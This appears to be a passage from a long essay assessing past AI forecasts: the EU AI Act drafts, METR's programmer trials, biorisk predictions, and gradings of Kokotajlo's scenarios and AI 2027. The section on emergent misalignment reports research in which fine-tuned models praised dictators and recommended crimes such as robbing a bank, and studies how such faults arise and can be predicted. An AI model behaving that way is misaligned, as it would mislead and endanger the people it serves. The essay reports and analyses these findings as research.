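Moravec's explanation fits laundry and desk work but not photographs, because seeing is one of the oldest skills animals have, yet computers could name objects in photos years before they could write a decent essay. They were also driving passengers around Phoenix before they could win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The supply of examples fits the table best. Ease of checking fits the recent gains in mathematics and programming, and METR's finding that models are weaker at work that requires judgement. But it doesn't explain why essays and pictures came so early, since no computer can reliably tell a good one from a bad one.

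Only Moravec clearly stated a general order in advance. He expected reasoning to come before perception and movement, but did not say whether AI would write poems before programs. Moravec's paradox can still improve a forecast. In 2025, Mayland used it to remind himself that a Millennium Prize problem might be easier for AI than it looked, which may partly explain his relatively high forecast.

Frey and Osborne had named both rival explanations by 2013. They wrote that computers do well when people can measure and readily evaluate success, and that with enough data, computers could already automate almost any task outside their three obstacles. But none of the nine ratings in their program measured how much data a job produces or how easily a computer could check the work. If they had used such ratings, programmers and translators would probably have come out higher and roofers lower. Wei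 proposed his law after reasoning models had already done well in mathematics and programming, so it explains those two fields after the fact.

In 2023 Frey and Osborne added another factor, how much harm a mistake does, which affects where AI is used rather than what it can do. A car that misreads the road can kill someone, while a chatbot that invents a reference for an essay causes little trouble. This explains why companies tested cars for years but released unreliable chatbots to everybody. Frey and Osborne expected companies to keep AI mostly in low-stakes settings until developers could make it robust and explain its decisions. Robotaxis have since spread to many more cities, although nobody can fully explain how their neural networks make decisions.

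### What lawmakers in the EU expected

The European Union's lawmakers also had to guess how people would use AI, and the official drafts of the AI Act show how their assumptions changed. The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 defined AI as software that could generate "content" as well as predictions, recommendations and decisions. An annex listed high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. Article 52 required companies to make sure people knew when they were talking to a machine, and required anyone who published a deepfake to disclose that it was fake.

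The Commission had anticipated chatbots and AI-generated images, but it still tied most duties to a system's *intended purpose*, the use its provider meant it for.

In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of national governments, made the first attempt to deal with general-purpose systems. Its proposed Article 52a mostly left them out, since selling such a system would not by itself bring it under the Act. France took over the chair and reversed this in May 2022, drafting duties for general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. The Council adopted a version of those duties on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The drafting had begun months earlier, which supports Uuk's view that ChatGPT did not simply take the negotiators by surprise.

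The European Parliament went further after ChatGPT. Its position of 14 June 2023 added Article 28b on *foundation models*, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The final law, Regulation 2024/1689, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, whatever the model's intended use.

The lawmakers were thus wrong largely about the form AI would take. They listed many of the right uses but assumed that each system would have its own. However, the drafts are only indirect evidence of what anyone believed. European product safety law already regulates goods by their intended use, and officials may have copied that approach because it was familiar, even if some of them expected more general systems.

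The final Act keeps the list of high-risk uses alongside the new chapter. If a company builds software for screening job applicants on a general-purpose model, the rules for hiring software apply to the product and the rules for general-purpose models apply to the model's developer.

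## Experiments whose results experts were asked to predict

People who run experiments can ask experts what they expect, whereas we have to guess from the drafts of the AI Act what officials believed. The experimenters describe an experiment to a group of experts and record each person's prediction before anyone knows the result. People who already know a result tend to remember having half expected it, but they can't change a recorded prediction. The result usually comes within months, and everyone has predicted the same measured quantity, so there is little to argue about.

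Many of these experiments measure what happens to people who use AI, so they can reveal effect errors that benchmark forecasts would miss.

### Coding tools that slowed programmers down

In early 2025 METR tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on open-source projects. On average they had five years' experience with their project, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

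The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tools they chose, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

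METR also gave a detailed description of the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate prediction. The table shows how each group thought AI would change the time a job takes, and how long a job that takes two hours without AI would take with it.

| | Change in time with AI | Two-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 73 minutes |
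| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 143 minutes |

All three groups expected AI to save time, but it slowed work down. METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower, so AI may have made almost no difference. There is some doubt about whether the forecasters had the direction wrong, but very little doubt that they had the size wrong, because a saving of more than a third is far outside the interval.

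This was an effect error, because the forecasters were wrong about what would happen when somebody who knew the code well used such a tool on it. The tools had much of the ability people credited them with. In METR's preliminary tests, AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution, although they left out documentation and tests that the projects required.

Screen recordings show that when the developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them. Earlier experiments had found time savings of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks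 such as writing a very basic web server. An expert who relied on those results could reasonably have made an optimistic forecast.

More surprisingly, the developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They were fairly good at judging which jobs would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But they did each job only once, with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

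Experience with AI sometimes corrects people's expectations. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial in which students without access to AI thought it would raise their test score by 25.5 percentage points, but the real gain was 3.9 points. Students with access, most of whom had used AI in an earlier session, estimated a gain of 3.0 points.

### Does the slowdown still hold?

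METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Neither result rules out a slowdown, because the interval runs from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones.

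METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI helps most, and METR thinks it probably understated the benefit.

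The 2025 finding still holds for early-2025 tools on large projects that the developers knew well, but it is a poor guide to what AI does for programmers in late 2026. The follow-up also makes the forecasters' mistake look more like an error about how fast AI would improve. If the returning developers saved about 18% of their time, they got most of the 24% saving that developers had predicted, less than a year late. The original forecasts were still wrong, because METR had asked about one trial with the tools of the time.

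Surveys can't easily replace such trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents said AI raised the value of their work by less, a factor of 1.4 to 2, since some of what AI speeds up isn't worth much. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers had been in 2025. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated.

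### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

Experts on biological risk underestimated how soon language models would match teams of virologists on a test. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when language models would reach certain levels of ability. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

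This was a speed error about an ability that the organisers had named and defined, but the date also affected the forecasters' estimates of danger. The median expert put the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. If AI matched the top virologists by early 2026, the median rose to 1.5%. Anyone who gave both of those answers can't consistently have thought that AI had more than a 20% chance of doing so, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. On learning about o3, that person should have raised the estimate of danger fivefold. (Epoch AI compared this study with the AI Digest survey, whose respondents had also underestimated biological risk ratings.)

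A language model's high score on a written test doesn't show that a beginner can use its advice in a laboratory. In 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested this with 153 novices, who had eight weeks to carry out steps involved in reconstructing a virus. The three main tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless type of virus. Half the novices could use the internet, and the other half could also use several language models, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the trial as the largest public one of its kind.

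In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people beforehand what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

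There were about five successes in one group and four in the other, too few to tell whether the models helped slightly or did some harm. But the results are enough to reject the forecasts for the group with language models, because even if the true rate had been the superforecasters' 16%, there would have been less than a 1% chance of so few successes.

The superforecasters came closest overall, mainly because they knew how often beginners fail, and they were almost right about novices who had only the internet. They were no better than the virologists at predicting how much AI would add. Going by the median forecasts, the superforecasters expected AI to raise the success rate by eight percentage points, which would double it, while the virologists expected a rise of ten points, which would increase it by a third.

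After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They now expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and only 11% in 2030. The panel had first expected AI to help more than it did, and its new forecasts will prove too low if newer models turn out to be much more helpful.

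In biology, experts underestimated models on written tasks and overestimated them in laboratory work, so shifting their timelines earlier or later would not have corrected both forecasts.

### Job interviews and research ideas

Experts can also expect too little of AI in practical use. In an experiment by the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs were given an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice, or a choice between the two. People still made the hiring decisions. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, about half the recruiters surveyed at the firm involved expected AI interviews to lead to the same rate of job offers, and another third expected a lower rate. In fact, candidates who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later.

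Most recruiters failed to predict an improvement, and a third predicted a decline. They were judging a possible replacement for themselves, which may have made them pessimistic. Chicago Booth also doesn't give the date of the survey, so this is weaker evidence of surprise than METR's trial, where the forecasts clearly came before the results.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked researchers which of two methods would work better, which is closer to predicting what will happen than how fast. They showed each of 45 pairs of ideas from published papers on language processing to five researchers who knew the topic. The majority chose correctly for 22 pairs (48.9%), about the same as guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on the results of older papers got 29 right.

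The test had only 45 pairs, so it could have missed some skill the researchers had. But they don't seem to have shared a strong, mistaken theory. Individual answers matched the majority 75% of the time, which is close to the 69% expected if five people each answered by tossing a coin.

### An accidental discovery

The researchers in these studies had decided what to measure, so they could ask for predictions about it. By contrast, Jan Betley and colleagues made a discovery by accident in early 2025, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Betley's team had *fine-tuned* a language model, which means training a finished model further, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when people asked it about things unrelated to code.

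Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. According to Nadaf (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley's team got such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

Betley's team asked other researchers to rate possible results before telling them the real ones. Such ratings can show whether a result seems likely to people who read it, but not whether they would have thought of it themselves. The team could list the real result only because it had already found it. If the team had written the questionnaire before finding the result by accident, it would more likely have asked how insecure the model's code would become.

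Later work has partly explained why this happens. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect by training models on bad advice about other subjects. One model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice, for instance, suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The researchers then separated the activity inside GPT-4o into patterns and looked for those that had grown stronger after such training. One pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

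On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and fine-tuning on bad advice brings out the villainous ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates similar patterns in other models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Nadaf found a related structure in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking it during fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

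Parts of the explanation remain in dispute. In Nadaf's fine-tuning runs, the code framed as educational produced at least as much misalignment as the plain insecure code, the opposite of what Betley's team had found. Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They found that it misbehaves most on questions that the original model represents similarly to the training examples, and that putting the same examples in another format cut misalignment by about half. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that the effect is brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on how long the training answers were.

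Li and colleagues call emergent misalignment predictable, and their method does predict, before fine-tuning, which questions a model will answer badly. But they developed it after Betley's team had shown that emergent misalignment occurs. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a set of over 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on given data would worsen one of 16 faults, such as flattery or deception. Leading AI models did little better than chance when asked these questions directly.

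A more elaborate system, which also used the results of earlier training runs, ranked a case where the fault appeared above one where it didn't about 80% of the time. Betley's finding gave researchers a reason to ask whether narrow training would have such broad effects. With enough past cases, they can now answer that question fairly well for many kinds of training.

### How predictable are ordinary experiments?

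Only a few experiments on AI have recorded experts' predictions in advance, and some of the panels were very small. Larger panels would only partly help. The 88 outside experts in METR's study give a good idea of what such experts believed, but they all predicted the same trial, so their mistake counts as only one surprise.

The famous cases are also likely to be the surprising ones. METR and Active Site arranged their forecasts before they knew the results, so they couldn't have picked trials in which the experts were wrong. But other people choose which results to discuss, and a trial in which AI saved 38% of programmers' time, as experts had predicted, would have attracted less attention.

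Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used a less selective sample, drawn from economics studies whose plans the researchers had registered in advance. Vivalt compared AI models' predictions with 1,459 published effects from 36 papers. On the most recent papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, a unit based on how much outcomes vary within a study, compared with 0.082 for always guessing the average effect from the other papers. Vivalt also cites earlier research in which human forecasters had predictive power but made systematic errors.

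Most of these studies were not about AI, and an AI made the new forecasts, so we can't infer from Vivalt's results how well experts would predict a typical AI trial. The results suggest that ordinary experiments are fairly predictable, and that a collection of well-known surprises makes experts look worse at predicting than they are. Vivalt asks what economists gain from experiments that barely change anyone's expectations.

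But Vivalt took the forecasting questions from the registered plans, so the questions cover only effects that the researchers already meant to measure. If Betley's team had registered a plan to study insecure code, that plan would probably not have led to a question about praise for dictators.

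## Scenarios written in advance and graded later

Surveys, forecasting tournaments and registered experiments start from a list of questions, while someone writing a scenario has to decide what happens next. In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT came out, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a scenario covering the following five years (Kokotajlo, 2021). He started with 2022 and wrote each later year as if his account of the years before it had come true.

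A survey respondent can predict useful AI assistants by 2026 without any idea how they will work. To write a scenario, Kokotajlo had to say what developers would build them from, what would come first, what people would do with them, and how one development would lead to another. A grader can therefore find mistakes in any of these details even where the dates are right.

A long story is also almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes 35 independent claims and each has an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that they all come true is about one in 2,500. Kokotajlo expected events to depart from his story quickly. Graders therefore mark each claim separately, and then have to judge whether the story as a whole still resembles what happened.

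### Kokotajlo's history of 2022 to 2026

| Claim, with its year in the story | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Companies turn language models into chatbots (2022) | ChatGPT came out that November | Held |
| Letting models run longer matters more than making them bigger (2025) | OpenAI's o1 and its successors did this from late 2024 | Held |
| Researchers tempt models to misbehave and get confusing results (2025) | They did, and argued about the results | Held |
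| AI assistants finally do useful work (2026) | Coding agents are in wide use | Held |
| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls (2024) | US controls began in late 2022 | Speed error |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts (2025) | A program called Cicero did so in 2022 | Speed error |
| New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | The factories were late and the shortage got worse | Speed error |
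| Assistants grow out of AI trained on games (2025–26) | They grew out of training on mathematics, code and web research | Form error |
| Chatbot use levels off and the hype fades (2024) | Both kept growing | Effect error |
| AI propaganda helps divide the internet into rival territories (2024–26) | No such division | Effect error |

Kokotajlo's predictions were most accurate on the technology. In an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he said he had kept asking what the obvious next step was. A program that predicts text can become a chatbot, a chatbot can write notes to itself before it answers, and several such programs can check one another's work. He thought he had been lucky with the exact years.

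In Diplomacy, players negotiate with one another and often betray their allies. Cicero played the game well three years before Kokotajlo expected, though only against people who didn't know they were playing a machine. A tournament that asked for the date would have recorded only that timing error, but Kokotajlo's story also described the method. In it, developers master Diplomacy by putting a language model inside a larger system and training the whole system by reinforcement learning, then use the same technique to build the assistants of 2026. Real agents did come from combining language models with reinforcement learning, but games had little to do with it. Kokotajlo predicted the right product in the right year but was wrong about how developers would train it.

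He also expected assistants to play video games with their users. He told Collier that he should have worked out the costs, because a model needs a lot of computing to follow a game on screen and the feature would bring in little money.

### What happened to the propaganda?

In the story, political campaigns in 2024 train models on polling data to find out which articles and posts shift people's opinions. By 2026 the internet has four main territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, and most people stay inside one of them.

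Soon after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo wrote that he had become a bit less worried about AI propaganda but that it was too early to judge. In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* listed the predicted rise in AI propaganda among the story's few failures. Kokotajlo told Collier in 2026 that he had "basically missed this". Later in the conversation he partly took that back, saying the effect might be as large as he had feared without anybody noticing, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

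That may be true of hidden persuasion, but not of the territories, which would be easy to see. Because Kokotajlo had given causes for what he predicted, he could suggest which one had failed. He still believed companies could use AI to steer opinion. But in 2021 he had also assumed that technology companies would go on favouring the left when they moderated posts, and that conservatives would respond by building their own internet. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and other companies became more neutral or changed sides. If his forecast had been just a 70% chance of "serious AI propaganda by 2026", with no causes, nobody could have told whether he had misjudged the technology or the politics.

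In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader graded the story's first three years. Of 35 claims, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. (The post's own totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) The share that were right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader had the impression that specific technical claims did better than claims about society, which fits the table above.

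In one part of the story, Kokotajlo predicted how chatbots would talk about their feelings, a question he says nobody was asking in 2021. He thought of it only when the story reached 2026 and he had to describe a world in which people talk to chatbots all day. He expected millions of people to ask chatbots whether they had feelings. Companies would at first want a consistent, inoffensive answer, but users would find a flat denial boring, and chatbots would eventually talk about their pains and pleasures and complain that the system was unjust. Companies did begin with flat denials, and some later gave them up. Anthropic, for example, wrote a long constitution to shape Claude's character. But chatbots mostly don't complain of injustice, and Kokotajlo now thinks he gave too much weight to market pressure.

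### *AI 2027* and its pace multiplier

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. On 3 April 2025 he and four others published a second scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds agents that help with its research. The agents fully automate programming in early 2027, and OpenBrain has a superintelligence by the end of that year.

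The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but their median dates were later. Scott Alexander, one of the five, suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning the authors saw only about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. Slower progress than the story describes therefore wouldn't by itself make the authors wrong.

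In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its scenario *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. It gave each quantity a multiplier for its actual pace relative to the scenario's, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast.

The value of the leading company makes a simple example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out. In the story, a company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months:

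2 months predicted ÷ 6 months taken = 0.33, or a third of the predicted pace.

If a quantity hasn't reached its predicted value yet, a grader can compare how far it has moved with how far it was predicted to move. In the story, the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain (2.5 of 13 points). But OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story.

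The 65% depends on how the Project combined such figures. It first averaged within categories, such as computing or revenue, and then across them, which gave results from 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The Project preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing, which it considered less informative than what the models could do. That reason is sensible, but using the median would also have been sensible, and it would have more than halved the gap the Project reported between the story and reality.

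On one measure, METR's task lengths, progress was slightly faster or much slower than predicted, depending on which forecast the authors graded. Task lengths were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The lowest multiplier belonged to the quantity that drives the plot, how much AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this had reached only 17% of its predicted value, and that the overall 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. The AI Futures Project explained the shortfall mainly by saying that it had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. In that case the story started from the wrong place, which is different from moving too slowly. (METR's trial with experienced developers, who worked more slowly with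 AI, was part of the evidence it was watching.)

Progress at 65% of the predicted speed would also shift the scenario's dates. The 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 would become 51. The progression from automated programming to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The Project expected growth in computing to slow down, and its adjusted dates were mid-2028 to mid-2030.

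### A lead that shrank

The authors judged most of AI 2027's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace. As predicted, companies advertised assistants that could book a trip or order a meal, but few people used them, while coding agents caught on much faster. The clearest miss was the leading company's advantage. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it, but the AI Futures Project estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months.

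Slowing the story to 65% of its speed makes this error worse, because a lead of three to nine months becomes one of about five to fourteen. The error is therefore about what happened rather than how fast. It matters because a company that is nine months ahead can stop to check whether its models are safe and still be ahead when it resumes, but a company that is three weeks ahead probably can't. A reader of the grading argued that no company was in the lead any longer, because each was ahead in different areas. If so, even a correct number of months would have been misleading.

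In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story again. Reality now seemed to be moving at 70% to 90% of the story's speed, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. The authors used 75%, and at that speed an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. They define this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for code.

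Some of the rise from 65% to 75% may have come from changes to the list of predictions. The Project dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had included a large error on SWE-bench Verified. It also dropped the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had been on pace, so the net effect is hard to guess. Its largest error was now overestimating how much the public would care about AI, which hardly changed in the survey it used as a measure. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had also overestimated public concern. The Project thought it might have picked a poor measure, since AI seemed more prominent than a year earlier.

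By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were using a different measure. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they took METR's estimate of how much faster than usual Anthropic was advancing and calculated that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance.

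Eleven days later Naam reached almost the opposite conclusion from the two companies' figures on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the tasks *AI 2027* implied AI could do were 111 times longer than those OpenAI's models managed and 114 times longer than those Google's managed. Both calculations could be roughly right, since AI can speed up research a good deal without doing very long tasks alone. If both are, no single multiplier describes how events compare with the scenario.

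The authors' forecasts got later during 2025, but in the first three months of 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Most other people had consistently underestimated the speed of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

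### When does a multiplier make sense?

Measuring the speed of events against a scenario is only meaningful if events are following the predicted course. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this in its description of the method. Forecasters write a detailed scenario, wait, and then check whether events are roughly on track. They estimate the speed and adjust the remaining dates only if they are.

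This check doesn't produce a number, and the multiplier can't replace it. The invented forecast of five milestones is an example. In world B, the milestones arrive in reverse order, so the multipliers are 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Their median is 1, which would put events exactly on pace. In world C, one system does all five jobs on the predicted dates, so every multiplier is 1 and the error doesn't show.

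The spread in world B would at least be a warning. *AI 2027*'s multipliers in February also varied widely, from 0.17 for the research speed-up to slightly above 1 for revenue. A grader who saw only the 65% might think the whole scenario was unfolding a little more slowly than predicted, when some parts had hardly started and others were ahead.

A multiplier can also make a claim harder to refute. In the story's chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power for them a priority. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project called this more of a miss, since it had seen no sign of such a merger. But mid-2026 was about 15 months after publication, and at 75% of the story's speed, 15 months of events take 20, so the merger wasn't due until December. A defender of the chapter could have called it late instead of wrong, and could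 do so again each time the multiplier fell. The AI Futures Project didn't use this defence, but scenario writers could rule it out by stating in advance how late an event can be before they count it as a failure.

*AI 2027* was also roughly right about how far China would trail. It put the leading Chinese company about six months behind OpenBrain's best models, and the Project estimated the real gap at about seven months.

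### *Situational Awareness* and the State of AI Report

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, that this would lead to superintelligence, and that the US government would take over the effort. Two years later, three of the essay's eight main predictions were on track. Models were overtaking college graduates at much office work, the computing and algorithms behind them were improving at about the rate he had expected, and investment was growing even faster. Two more predictions were still open, that AI could do an AI researcher's work by 2027 and that there would be a government project by 2027 or 2028. Another two were about later years, so it was too early to judge them.

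Aschenbrenner was wrong about open models, which anybody can download and run. He expected them to fade as the leading companies kept their best methods secret. The very best models are still closed, but in mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were three to six months behind them and much cheaper. A large part of his essay's advice was to lock down the laboratories so that America would keep a lasting lead, and a lead of a few months is a weak basis for that. As with the gap between companies in *AI 2027*, new dates wouldn't repair the argument, because one of its premises was wrong. A tally of three predictions on track and one wrong understates this error, because it gives every prediction the same weight.

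The yearly State of AI Report (2026) makes about ten separate predictions for the following twelve months instead of telling a connected story. Its authors have graded 69 of them since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48% right, or 57% counting each partial hit as half. Many were about unusual events, such as a particular merger, so these rates shouldn't be judged against the 50% expected from a coin toss.

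The authors attribute their misses to "timing, more than direction". In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Asian chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. This is a fair example of a speed error, but they don't say how many of their misses were of this type, and others were predicted mergers and acquisitions that never happened.

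Their marking is also harsher on errors about timing than on some errors about what happens. A prediction gets no marks if the event happens a year late, but it can get half marks if the trend is right and the company is wrong. In an analysis of the first 59 predictions, with half marks for partial hits, they scored 75% on industry and 63% on research but only 38% on both geopolitics and investment, which had just four predictions each. Still, the pattern is similar to Kokotajlo's results. He was better at predicting what developers would build than what governments and factories would do.

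### Easy claims and friendly graders

*AI 2027* and the State of AI Report grade their own predictions. Both publish their reasons, and the AI Futures Project has reported errors that its readers might never have noticed. But many of the grades are matters of judgement, and an author may remember what he meant rather than what he wrote. When Collier suggested that Kokotajlo had been too optimistic about the physical world, Kokotajlo replied that he had also predicted no self-driving cars. His story says that in 2023 they don't seem to be coming any time soon. Waymo had opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix ten months before he wrote the story, so he seems to have been too pessimistic on this point.

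Outside graders disagree as well. Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* calls this one of his most impressive predictions. Collier listed it among the things that didn't happen, because some companies had trained bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from the autumn of 2025, found events only about one month behind the story in *AI 2027*. That would be over 80% of the scenario's pace, well above the 65% its authors estimated a few months later.

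Vague claims are the easiest to mark correct. The 2025 grader turned Kokotajlo's sentence "The hype is building" into a prediction for 2022, but someone could probably have marked it correct in any year. Other claims were already true when they were made. *AI 2027* describes how a company trains a model to predict text, then to follow instructions, then to obey a written list of rules. The AI Futures Project admitted that this was already the case when the story came out and called it an easy prediction.

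The 2025 grader partly addressed this by marking each claim for difficulty as well as correctness, from 1 for a claim that was already common knowledge to 5 for one with no trend behind it. But the grader spent only about an hour on the exercise, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The grader also tested whether OpenAI's o3-mini could automate the grading. Its correctness marks differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, partly because it couldn't search the web. It also found two predictions that the grader had overlooked, which shows that different graders can count different numbers of claims in the same story.

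Kokotajlo anticipated that critics would use hindsight against him, and he asked them to produce their own story from 2021 that was as detailed as his and more accurate. The challenge is fair, and few people could meet it. But readers in 2026 discuss his story largely because so much of it came true. He wrote it for a workshop on such stories, and grading everything the participants wrote would better test whether scenarios in general can predict what AI will be like.

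## Can forecasting methods handle questions nobody asked?

Writing his scenario led Kokotajlo to ask how chatbots would talk about their feelings. If the philosopher Karl Popper was right, there are other questions that nobody writing a scenario could have thought to ask. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked theories, above all Marxism, that claimed to predict the course of history. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict this growth by rational or scientific methods, so nobody can predict history either.

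Popper defended the claim about knowledge by pointing out that we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. Mises Wire, an online magazine, mentions the reply that Marx described tendencies and made no unconditional predictions. Forecasters who give probabilities could reply in the same way, but they still need an event to give a probability to.

### Predicting the wheel

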